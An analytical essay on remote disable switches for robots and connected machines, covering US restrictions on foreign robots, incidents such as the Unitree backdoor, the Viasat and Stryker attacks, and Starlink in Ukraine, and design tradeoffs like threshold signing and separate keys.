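Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorize certain products that contain "logic-bearing" components, such as processors, from companies named on the Covered List. This rule addresses the danger of a hidden switch more directly, because it applies regardless of where the finished product comes from or how little the chip costs. Nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a video transmitter that contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary.

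However, the rule doesn't cover chips from a robot maker that the list doesn't name, even if that company's finished robots are barred as foreign-made. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) also notes that no complete register of the named companies' subsidiaries exists. Huawei's 2023 filing left out the chip subsidiary in question.

On the same day in October, the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to modify the hardware of guided vehicles already working in its factories. It was the first such waiver for robots, and the changes are confidential. A buyer that depends on a barred machine may therefore be able to keep it running if the FCC grants a waiver.

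On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security, which may lead to tariffs. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that no duty has changed yet and that officials have 180 days, until about 26 April 2027, to report on negotiations with trading partners.

### Two bills in Congress

In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced a bill on federal purchases, which the FCC's listing does not cover. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots made by companies from China and a few other adversary countries, or by those companies' subsidiaries. A year after becoming law, it would also bar agencies from operating these robots and bar recipients of federal money from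 spending it on them.

Four departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, could still use these robots for certain research, investigations and protective work. They could also use a robot modified to stop exchanging data with any company covered by the bill, if the agency head found no cybersecurity risk to national security. This condition, unlike one based on the cost of components, concerns what the machine can do. A robot that can't download anything from its maker can't receive a disabling update, although a timer already hidden in the firmware could still disable it.

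The other bill, the June 2026 GUARD Act, would give national security agencies one year to review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. According to the House Select Committee on China, whose chairman, John Moolenaar, is a sponsor, robots found to pose an unacceptable risk would go on the Covered List, and any robot the agencies failed to review in time would go on automatically. Its manufacturer would then lose its market even if nobody had found anything wrong with the robot. Moolenaar also offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) exempts NATO members and other allies.

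Neither bill appears to have become law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the GUARD Act on 22 July, six days before the FCC's listing made much of it redundant. The House version of the American Security Robotics Act went to committee in April and seems to have stayed there. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, that the House had passed a separate bill that would ban the US military from using Chinese robots. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

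The FCC's listing depends mainly on where a robot comes from, while the American Security Robotics Act would depend on who makes it, and this difference matters in ordinary cases.

| Robot | FCC listing | American Security Robotics Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| New humanoid that a German company builds in Germany | Barred without conditional approval | Allowed |
| New humanoid that a US company builds in Ohio with 60% American and 40% Japanese parts | Barred without conditional approval, unless the off-the-shelf exception applies | Allowed |
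| New humanoid that a Chinese company's subsidiary builds in Ohio with 70% American parts | Allowed, unless the list names the company | Barred for federal agencies |
| Older Chinese model that the FCC has already authorized | Allowed | Barred for federal agencies |

The third robot might take all its software updates from China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) observes that the text of the FCC's ban does not single out a country, but that people widely understand it to target China. If that is the aim, testing where a product is made is a clumsy way to achieve it.

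### Security or protectionism

Supporters of exclusion worry about remote disruption and about dependence. Alden says a foreign maker could use its access to withhold updates, deactivate robots remotely or direct them to attack people and infrastructure. Rules that keep data inside the United States address none of these threats. Officials also cite cases in which outsiders gained access to foreign-made robots. On dependence, Alden argues that acting now is far cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. China's treatment of Skydio and its large share of humanoid production give this argument some weight.

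Critics suspect that the restrictions are really meant to protect American manufacturers. In *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, an article in the trade magazine IMPO, the security consultant John Strand says that they can feel like "market protectionism wrapped in the language of national security". He argues that any technology with software has vulnerabilities, so almost everything would fail the same standard.

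There is good evidence that these restrictions have an economic motive. Alden, who favours the ban, calls it both industrial policy and a security measure. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects praise for the ban from Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, which compete with the makers of the excluded robots. The Pentagon has said that when it reassesses its exemption for security-tested foreign drones, it will consider whether importing them threatens the resilience of the domestic drone industry. In August 2026 the FCC stopped treating power inverters as foreign-made if they qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, although qualifying for the credit does not show that their code is safe.

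Still, the security risk can be real even if the ban has an economic motive, and the two are hard to separate. If no trusted company makes humanoids at a bearable price, buyers will press for exceptions until the ban excludes little. A lasting ban on Chinese robots therefore requires building a domestic industry. This doesn't explain why the ban has to include German robots. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, objects that equipment from a close ally does not pose the same security concerns, and the GUARD Act amendment shows that lawmakers can write a short exemption for allies.

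The ban will also be expensive. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, estimates that the year's Covered List actions will cost $5.3 billion over five years. The FCC says that companies with conditional approval have promised $4.4 billion in US investment and 4,700 jobs. Both figures come from interested parties and cover more than robots. The promised investment is not a saving, so it can't be subtracted from the cost.

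### Inspecting the machine instead

Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the firmware security company Finite State, accepts that the risks are real but told IMPO that security is "a property of engineering, not geography". He wants the government to assess the devices themselves and cites as a model the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products wherever they come from. That law would probably catch careless engineering better than the American test does. But it also requires makers to provide security updates, so a hostile maker would keep its update channel.

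In the same article, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of such proposals that inspectors can examine firmware but cannot reach every layer of the hardware. An intelligence agency could alter a single unit on the production line or in transit, so inspectors could not infer from a clean sample that the next unit is clean.

He is right about a single sabotaged robot, but an attacker who wants to switch off a fleet has to alter many. If a tenth of the robots contain a modified chip, and inspectors take apart 30 at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one altered unit (1 − 0.9³⁰). They would also have to recognise the modification, and Krell's doubts about hardware matter most here. If the switch is part of the design, every unit has it, so inspectors have no clean unit to compare it with.

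Inspecting or banning new models does not deal with robots already in use. Seemant Sehgal, who heads the security company BreachLock, calls blocking imports without a plan for these machines "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), which supports tighter restrictions, acknowledges that thousands of authorized devices with components from listed companies remain installed across the country.

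Suppose American businesses own 20,000 robots from distrusted suppliers and retire 15% of them each year. After four years, about 10,400 would still be in service (20,000 × 0.85⁴), even if nobody bought more. Since the older models are still on sale, the number in service could rise instead.

### A switch in a robot made at home

Domestic manufacture can change who is able to use a hidden switch, but it does not remove the switch. An American maker can still stop its robots with an update. However, the Chinese government cannot simply order an American company to do so, as it ordered the factory in Dongguan to stop supplying Skydio. It would have to break into the company's network, recruit an employee or tamper with an imported part. US courts and investigators can also demand the company's records and question its engineers.

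Under the FCC's test, a robot can qualify as domestic with up to 35% of its components, by cost, from abroad, and with software that engineers in another country wrote and continue to update. The FCC has proposed that makers disclose lists of the software and hardware components in their products. These lists could reveal a foreign radio module that the cost test misses, but they would not let a robot's owner refuse an update, whether the order to send it came from abroad or from within the United States.

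## Does a disable mechanism create a single point of attack?

If an army can stop two hundred quadcopters with one signed command, an enemy who gets hold of the signing key can stop them too. The argument that remote disable therefore makes a fleet less secure has three premises:

- A switch that reaches a whole fleet is a capability that people other than the owner could use.
- An adversary can steal the key, forge a command or coerce someone who holds the key.
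- One hostile use would do more harm than the switch prevents.

*Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria, describes this danger in "smart" electricity meters. Energy companies were starting to install meters with a remote off switch, which they wanted mainly so that they could move customers who didn't pay their bills onto prepayment. In the paper's scenario, an attacker takes over the central computer that controls a country's meters. The attacker orders every meter to cut the power and then to replace its cryptographic key with one that the energy company doesn't know, so the company can't turn the power back on. Electricians have to wire around the meters house by house, and replacing them all takes years.

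This attack is so destructive because the attacker also changes the keys. If the keys stayed the same, the company could send an "on" command after removing the attacker. A robot fleet has the same weakness if a single channel can both stop the robots and change their keys.

A fleet-wide update channel, like a fleet-wide off switch, lets whoever controls it affect every machine at once. Anderson and Fuloria thought that a bad software upgrade could do as much damage as the off switch. They note that technicians can repair a hundred routers in a few hours after a faulty upgrade, but the same fault in eight million meters would be a catastrophe. An owner who refuses an off switch but accepts remote updates therefore keeps much of the danger.

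### Robots that outsiders could reach

Unitree sold its Go1 robot dog with an undocumented remote-access service that connected to a server when the robot was online. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, an entry in a US government database of security flaws, anyone with the right key could take complete control of the robot remotely. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that outsiders could also locate the robots and watch their live camera feeds without logging in.

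Few robots may have been exposed at any one time. The service's records showed that 1,919 robots had connected at some point, but only two were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the researchers who found the service, could not tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on its customers or had been careless. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key and that it had shut the service down.

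In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a more serious flaw, this one in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. It gave an attacker complete control of two four-legged models and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. The researchers described this spread as a possibility, and their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

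An attack of this kind needs no central server. If the number of infected robots in a large warehouse doubled every ten minutes, one infection would grow to more than a thousand in under two hours. So machines that run identical software can share a single weakness even if no disable switch reaches them all.

Software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found another flaw by accident while trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted the credential for his own robot as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of their owners' homes. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* describes him as gaining control of the robots, which would have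 allowed him to stop them too. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI told Popular Science that it had resolved the issue (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*), but TechRadar reported that the fix was incomplete.

US officials cited all three incidents as evidence when they put foreign-made robots on the Covered List, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The weak points were a remote-management service, a Wi-Fi setup feature and a customer account system. None of the incidents involved a deliberate disable function, so leaving out off switches would not have made Unitree's and DJI's robots any safer from these intrusions.

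### Machines that someone did switch off

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers knocked out satellite internet modems across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the network operator's own account, reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. The attackers got into the part of the network that technicians used to manage the modems and sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could not reconnect.

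Attackers used maintenance commands to disable Viasat modems, even though Viasat had no built-in function for disabling them all. A factory update could restore the modems, but Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was faster, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*.

In March 2026 attackers used a company's own remote-disable function against it. Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment, managed its staff's computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, which lets a company erase a lost or stolen device remotely. The attackers took over one administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest privileges, and erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that number second-hand from an unnamed source. The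 hacking group that claimed the attack put the total above 200,000, but it had reason to exaggerate. An anonymous source also told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers used the remote-wipe command.

The owner of a machine can lose the use of it through a disable function even if no outsider breaks in. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. (An inverter converts current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use.) The cause was reportedly a deliberate lock that Deye controlled, used during a commercial dispute over who could sell the inverters in which countries. The number of inverters affected is unknown, and the public evidence is thinner than for Viasat or Stryker. When US officials added foreign-made inverters to the covered list in July 2026, they warned that foreign firms might be able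 to disable them remotely, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*.

| Case | Machines exposed or disabled | What someone could do, or did | What was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 1,919 connected at some time, two still active | Watch and control the robot | Ordinary remote access, hidden from owners |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw | Four models, number unknown | Control the robot and infect others | Ordinary Wi-Fi setup |
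| DJI Romo | Nearly 7,000 | Watch and listen, and reportedly control | Ordinary customer accounts |
| Viasat modems | Thousands in Ukraine, tens of thousands elsewhere | Disabled them | Ordinary management commands |
| Stryker devices | Nearly 80,000, by one source's account | Erased them | Deliberate remote-wipe function |
| Deye inverters | Unknown | Disabled them | Apparently a deliberate lock |

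These cases strongly support the premise that adversaries can get access. They usually did so by stealing or misusing valid credentials, or because a system accepted credentials it should have refused, and nobody had to break a digital signature. Coercion is harder to document, but China's order to Skydio's battery supplier shows that a government can make a company act against a customer. An insider might act without orders. In ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, Hunn, a critic of Britain's smart meters, said that a programmer working on them could insert code to switch off every meter on a chosen date a year later.

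Ordinary remote access was to blame in four of the six cases, so the single-point argument applies to connected machines in general. But a deliberate disable function makes an attacker's work easier. At Stryker, the attackers didn't need to write malicious software because the company already had a tested command that erased its devices.

### Shutdown, takeover and blocked stops

An attacker may want to stop machines that their owner needs (a hostile shutdown), use the machines himself (a hostile takeover), or block a legitimate stop so that a machine already doing harm continues. "Hacking the off switch" can mean any of these, and a defence against one may make another easier.

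The Viasat attack disabled modems and cut off remote commands to a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon operated in Germany, according to a Johns Hopkins paper cited by Aerospace America. An operator would have needed another way to stop one of those turbines. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker who took over a Unitree robot through its Bluetooth flaw could also secretly prevent it from installing new firmware. That would stop the maker from fixing the flaw.

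How easily an attacker can cause each harm depends on the design.

| Design | Hostile shutdown | Hostile takeover | Blocking a legitimate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command by radio | Needs a stolen key or a forged command | Impossible through this channel if it can only stop the machine | Jamming is enough |
| Authorization that must keep arriving by radio | Jamming is enough | Needs another way in | Needs a stolen key or a forged permission |
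| Remote software updates | Needs the update key or a flaw in the checks | Needs the same | Needs the same |
| Button on the machine | Somebody must reach it | Needs another way in | Guarding the machine is enough |

Replacing a stop command with an authorization therefore makes a legitimate stop harder to block but a hostile shutdown easier to cause. The update channel is the most dangerous because anyone who captures it can cause all three harms.

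### Whether one hostile use outweighs the benefit

Suppose the owner has a chance *p* each year of needing to stop the fleet, and doing so would prevent a loss *B*. The switch also adds a chance *q* each year of a hostile shutdown, which would cause a loss *L*. On average, the switch is worth having if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *L*

For the quadcopters, suppose *p* is 2% and *B* is $10 million, so the switch saves $200,000 a year on average. If *q* is 0.5% and an average hostile shutdown costs $30 million, the expected loss is $150,000 a year, and the army should keep the switch. But an enemy can time a shutdown to do the most damage, which doesn't happen with malfunctions. If the enemy waits for the night of an assault, when the loss might be $100 million, the expected loss rises to $500,000 a year, and the army would be better off without the switch.

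If the same shutdown cost a warehouse one day of work worth $1 million, the expected loss would be only $5,000 a year. The premise that one hostile use outweighs the benefit is therefore much more plausible for weapons in a war than for warehouse robots.

The value of *q* has to exclude attacks that would happen without the switch. If the quadcopters accept updates by radio, an enemy who could steal the stop key might have stolen the update key instead, so the switch adds little risk. If they accept no other remote commands, the switch may be the only way to attack them remotely, and it accounts for nearly all of the risk.

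Whoever decides whether to install the switch may not bear the loss either. In *On the security economics of electricity metering*, Anderson and Fuloria point out that the utility wants to be able to disable any meter to reduce theft. A national blackout would cost the country far more than it cost the utility, so the utility has too little reason to worry about *q*. A robot maker that wants a switch to enforce its payment terms is in a similar position.

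### A channel that can stop but not steer

One way to address the single-point argument is to give the stop command its own receiver, wired to the motor drivers, that can't steer the machine or change its software. An attacker who captures this channel can stop the fleet but can't use it against its owner. US test ranges use similar receivers to end a missile's flight.

An attacker who can only stop machines can still do a lot of damage, for example by choosing when a quadcopter falls or by blocking traffic with half a city's delivery robots as they cross the road. The stop command should therefore bring each machine to its safe state. That may require working sensors and control software, in which case a simple command channel is not enough to guarantee a safe result.

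Allowing the same channel to restart the machines adds another danger. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), a paper on attacks that use the remote switches in electricity meters, notes that repeatedly switching many customers off and on could disturb the power grid's frequency. An attacker could switch a robot's motors off and on repeatedly in the same way. A latch, which keeps the machine stopped until somebody resets it by hand, prevents this but slows recovery. If resetting a robot takes five minutes, twenty technicians would each have to work about 42 hours to restart 10,000 of them.

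A milder command can sometimes serve the same purpose. In a power shortage, Anderson and Fuloria propose that the electricity company raise the price for customers who had agreed to interruptions, instead of cutting them off. An attacker then has less to gain from capturing the command. For an armed drone, "hold fire" is milder than "land", although the drone could still ram something.

### Switches on the machine itself

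A red button on a robot's back that cuts motor power directly still works if an intruder controls the robot's cloud account, and it doesn't give a remote attacker a way to stop the fleet. The drawback is that someone has to reach the button, as the humanoid in Beijing showed.

A local switch that turns a machine back on is more problematic. It would let an owner recover quickly from a hostile shutdown, but a thief could use it too, which would make a drone's licence ineffective. Anderson and Fuloria similarly rejected an emergency "on" switch for meters because criminals might use it to turn prepayment meters back into credit meters.

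Some prepayment meters compromise by letting a customer who runs out of credit press a button for about 20 more kilowatt-hours, enough to keep the lights on until she can buy more. A drone could similarly allow one half-hour flight after its licence fails. The owner could then fly every drone once more during a hostile shutdown, but an enemy would also get one flight from each drone it captured. That would be tolerable for a crop sprayer but probably not for an attack drone, which needs only one flight to carry out an attack.

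### Independent hardware

A stop circuit should keep working even if an attacker controls the robot's main computer. It therefore needs its own processor, power supply and key, and software that the main computer cannot change. Anderson and Fuloria describe meters in which the unit that measures electricity leaves the factory sealed and never accepts upgrades, while a separate unit handles communications and prices. A sealed stop circuit would protect against a malicious update, but engineers would have to visit every robot to fix a fault in it.

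Keeping systems separate also limits what one intruder can reach. Stryker said the attack stayed within its internal Microsoft systems and did not affect its medical products, including those that connect to a network. If the company had managed hospital equipment through the same accounts, the attackers might have disabled machines that patients needed.

A machine's disable controls can be independent of each other and still depend on a single authority. Ansari compares two designs for AI chips. One puts the controls in a single processor inside a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure on the chip. The other, Petrie's embedded off-switches, uses thousands of separate blocks. But if the blocks all accept licences from the same authority, someone who steals that authority's signing key can defeat every block without touching the chip.

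### Separate keys and limits on reach

The army could divide its two hundred quadcopters into ten units of twenty, each with its own key. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft, independently of the others. The average loss is ten drones, the same as with one key for the whole fleet. But the enemy has a 5% chance of being able to stop all two hundred if they share one key, and only about one chance in ten trillion if there are ten keys, although the chance that he can stop at least one unit rises to 40%. A base can usually survive the loss of one unit, so ten keys are much better.

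This works only if the keys are really separate. The DJI servers accepted one robot's credential for thousands of others, and the Unitree robots with the Bluetooth flaw all used the same built-in encryption keys. If the army stores its ten keys on one computer, an intruder on that computer can steal all ten.

Limiting how quickly commands take effect gives the owner time to notice an attack. Anderson and Fuloria suggest a device that normally lets only a few thousand meters a day move to another company's control, so that a thief with a stolen key could not take them all at once. They also want customers to get perhaps fourteen days' warning before a meter switches to prepayment. According to ITPro, the British government invited the intelligence agency GCHQ to help design layers of security that would prevent anyone from disconnecting all the meters at the same time.

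If Intune had allowed only 500 erasures an hour, the Stryker attackers would have reached 1,500 devices in their three hours. But under the same limit, a company with 80,000 robots would need almost a week to stop them all if a faulty update made them dangerous. Fourteen days' notice is also far too long when a robot is causing damage, though it is reasonable when the reason for disabling it is an unpaid bill.

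A designer can ease this conflict by requiring more approvals for commands that reach more machines. For example, stopping a single drone might require approval from one operator, stopping a unit from two officers, and stopping the whole fleet from four. The device that checks these approvals has to be separate from the server that sends the commands, or an intruder on the server could remove the approval requirement.

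After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to limit which devices each administrator can reach and to require a second administrator's approval before anyone erases a device. The attackers' first steps show how a thief could get around the approval rule with one stolen account. If that account can create another administrator, the thief can use the new account to give the second approval. The rule must therefore also cover the appointment of administrators, and CISA does recommend requiring approval for changes to their roles.

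### Five key holders

Threshold signing applies the second-approval idea to cryptographic keys. Suppose each of five key holders has a 5% chance of having been compromised by an attacker and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the owner needs a signature. Suppose also that all these events are independent.

If the machines require all five signatures, an attacker can forge an order only if he has compromised everyone:

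0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million.

But one missing holder can block a valid order, and the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

If any one signature is enough, the attacker succeeds 22.6% of the time, and a valid order almost always gets through.

With a threshold of three, the attacker needs at least three of the five. There are ten ways to choose exactly three holders, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five:

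10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The chance of blocking a valid order is also 0.12%, because three missing holders leave only two who can sign.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can forge an order | Chance that a valid order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

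A single key holder with the same weaknesses would have a 5% chance of each failure, so requiring three of five key holders makes both failures about 43 times less likely. This is a strong reply to the objection that a disable mechanism must have a single point of attack.

The table somewhat understates the chance that a valid order is blocked, because its figures count compromised holders as still signing valid orders. If the attacker can make those holders refuse, and no holder is both compromised and unavailable, each holder has a 10% chance of failing to sign. With a threshold of three, the chance that a valid order is blocked then rises from 0.12% to about 0.86%.

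The mathematics also doesn't determine how long to wait for a missing signature, and a third signature that takes ten minutes to arrive is too late to stop a runaway drone. Ansari found no prototype of a related proposal to require several parties to approve each large AI training run, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

### Failures that come together

The figures for five holders depend heavily on the holders being compromised independently. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw lets an attacker into every one. With a threshold of three, the attacker's chance of forging an order rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. With a threshold of five, it rises from 3 in 10 million to 1%, more than 30,000 times higher. Raising the threshold from three to five hardly helps in this case, because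 the shared flaw gives the attacker all five signatures.

A single failure can also block valid orders. If there is a 2% chance that a communications failure will cut off all five holders, a valid order has at least a 2% chance of failing, even if only one signature is required.

Anderson and Fuloria describe a less obvious way for an attacker to get around every key at once. A meter needs a way to check which energy companies may control it, so its maker might sign a certificate for each company's key. Someone who steals the maker's key could then certify keys of his own, and the meters would accept them as genuine. Dividing control of a robot fleet among five key holders would not protect against this attack if one registrar could replace them all.

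The paper suggests building a second public key into each meter to recover from such a theft. The matching secret key stays offline, perhaps in a bank vault, and the maker can use it to cancel the stolen key. This helps only if the stolen key can't be used to change the backup key. An offline key also takes time to reach, so it is better for restoring a fleet than for stopping one in an emergency.

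Using different hardware and software for each key holder makes shared flaws less likely. Anderson and Fuloria saw some value in the possibility that Britain would have eighteen combinations of meter and company software, since one error might then affect only some homes. But each additional version needs its own testing and repairs, and a small robot maker may not be able to maintain even two properly. Diversity also does not help much against an intruder who is good at finding many different flaws, and Clark, in *Import AI 430*, warns that a hostile AI might take over all of Unitree's robots at once.

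### Opposite thresholds for stops and licences

A stop command halts machines, while a licence renewal keeps them running, so requiring the same number of signatures for both can make one scheme safe and the other dangerous.

| What the owner most wants to prevent | Stop command should need | Licence renewal should need |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile shutdown | Many signatures | Few signatures |
| A stolen or rogue machine that keeps running | Few signatures | Many signatures |

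An army that fears a hostile shutdown might require four of five holders to sign a stop command. With licences, requiring two signatures for a renewal gives the same protection, because an attacker would have to keep four holders from signing until the drones' licences expired. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign a stop command, a renewal threshold of *n* + 1 − *k* means that *k* holders must also withhold their signatures to stop the fleet. With five holders, the two thresholds are equal only when both are three.

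Many fleets would have both a stop command and an expiring licence, and an attacker would use whichever was easier. If the army required four signatures for each, the attacker would need four compromised holders to send a stop command but only two to block a renewal. Using the earlier figures, the chance that at least two holders are compromised is 2.3%, against 0.003% for four. The licence would therefore be easier to attack, though the army would have until the current licences expired to replace the holders who refused to sign.

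## When a company or a foreign supplier holds the off switch

A supplier can keep a signing key when it sells a machine, so it doesn't need to steal one to disable the machine later. If a supplier can stop the machines it sold, the buyer can use them only as long as the supplier, or a government that can give the supplier orders, allows it. The contract may state this condition, or the buyer may discover it during a dispute.

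The seller can stop a machine or make it less useful without an explicit switch, by withholding something the machine depends on. These methods differ mainly in how much time the buyer has to find a way around them.

| What the seller controls | What happens if the seller refuses | How soon | How the buyer can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command or licence | The machine stops | At once, or when the licence ends | Hold the key itself, or remove the lock |
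| Network | The machine loses contact but may work alone | At once | Arrange a second network |
| Data, such as maps or enemy radar signals | The machine runs but makes more mistakes | Weeks or months | Learn to compile the data |
| Spare parts | Machines drop out of use one by one | Months | Build up a stock |
| Software updates | Faults and security holes remain | Months or years | Obtain the source code and the update key |

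### The tractors from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer. In May, CNN reported that the troops had moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away, and found that the machines had been locked remotely. Satellite trackers showed where the machines had gone. CNN relied on an unnamed businessman and did not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer had sent the command to lock them.

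The machines belonged to the dealer, so few people would question the right to lock them. The lock kept the thieves from harvesting with the machines, but they could still sell them for parts, and CNN's source said they were looking for someone to bypass the lock. They might have found someone, since in August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to take full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's touchscreen, given physical access to it.

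A remote lock is most effective the first time it is used, before thieves learn to disconnect the antenna. Farmers who own the same equipment also learn that someone else can lock their machines, which gives them a reason to look for a bypass too.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where they have no secure network, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX can refuse service to a single terminal (the dish and its electronics) or to a whole area.

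In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide explosive boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink had no coverage near Crimea, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a request to provide it, saying that he did not want the company to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

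Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered a shutdown of Starlink service in autumn 2022, in an area that included part of the Kherson region, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Neither account mentions a government order, so Musk seems to have acted on his authority as head of the company. Ukraine gained some protection in 2023, when the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for it under contract.

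Russian troops also used Starlink, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some terminals came through third countries and were registered to front men. By the end of 2025, Russian forces were attaching them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian News reported in early 2026 that they had also fitted terminals to the BM-35, a drone with a range of up to 500 kilometres. With a satellite link, an operator can steer such a drone all the way to a moving target.

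SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February 2026. The next day Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "white list" of permitted terminals and said that all others would lose service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). The Ukrainian cabinet approved the list, the defence ministry runs it and SpaceX enforces it. Soldiers register through military software, companies through a government website, and civilians at an office with identity papers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*. The ministry also announced that even authorized terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, which would stop a fast drone from using one. But in the same guidance the ministry promises verified users service "without restrictions", so it is unclear who the speed limit still applies to.

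Under the whitelist, a Starlink terminal works only if it is registered, so SpaceX doesn't need to identify the enemy's terminals. If SpaceX had only blocked terminals that it knew to be Russian, the Russians could have replaced each one under a new name. But a Ukrainian unit also loses its connection if a volunteer bought its terminal and nobody registered it. A registered terminal that the Russians capture will keep working until Ukraine removes it from the list.

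The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, assessed soon afterwards that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. An adviser to Fedorov known as "Flash" claimed that it had been a catastrophe for Russian command and had halted assaults, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. He had an obvious interest in encouraging his own side, so the institute's more modest claim is safer to rely on. The block also leaves a gap, according to Euromaidan Press, because drones can carry mobile-phone modems with stolen SIM cards, which presumably work wherever there is a phone signal.

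Refusing a terminal's connection loses less of its effectiveness after the first use than locking a tractor does. Russian engineers can take a terminal apart, but that doesn't make SpaceX's satellites carry its traffic. To get around the refusal, Russia needs another network or a way to pass as a registered user.

Ukraine is very vulnerable if SpaceX refuses to provide service. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Ukraine's government could decide which Starlink terminals to put on the approved list, but it could not make SpaceX serve them.

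### The F-35 and its supply of data and parts

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. According to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, European newspapers then revived an old claim that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, the American stealth fighter. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, replied that he had seen no sign of this and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." A page on the website of Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated social media rumour.

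No public evidence contradicts the denial, but it came from the seller, and most buyers can't check the aircraft's millions of lines of code themselves.

Vansina's answer also pointed to a real dependence, because F-35 users draw on spare parts that circulate among the countries flying the jet. Suppose an air force's 60 jets use 12 of a certain part each month, and it keeps 60 spares of that part. If the supplier stops deliveries, the stock lasts five months. If the jets fly twice as much in a war, it lasts about ten weeks. After that, mechanics have to strip some jets for parts to keep others flying.

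The F-35 also needs mission data files, which help it recognise enemy radars and plan a route around them. Laboratories in the United States prepare these files for most foreign users. A jet with old files can still take off and fire, but it may not recognise a radar that the enemy has changed. Israel depends less on this arrangement because it negotiated the right to add its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

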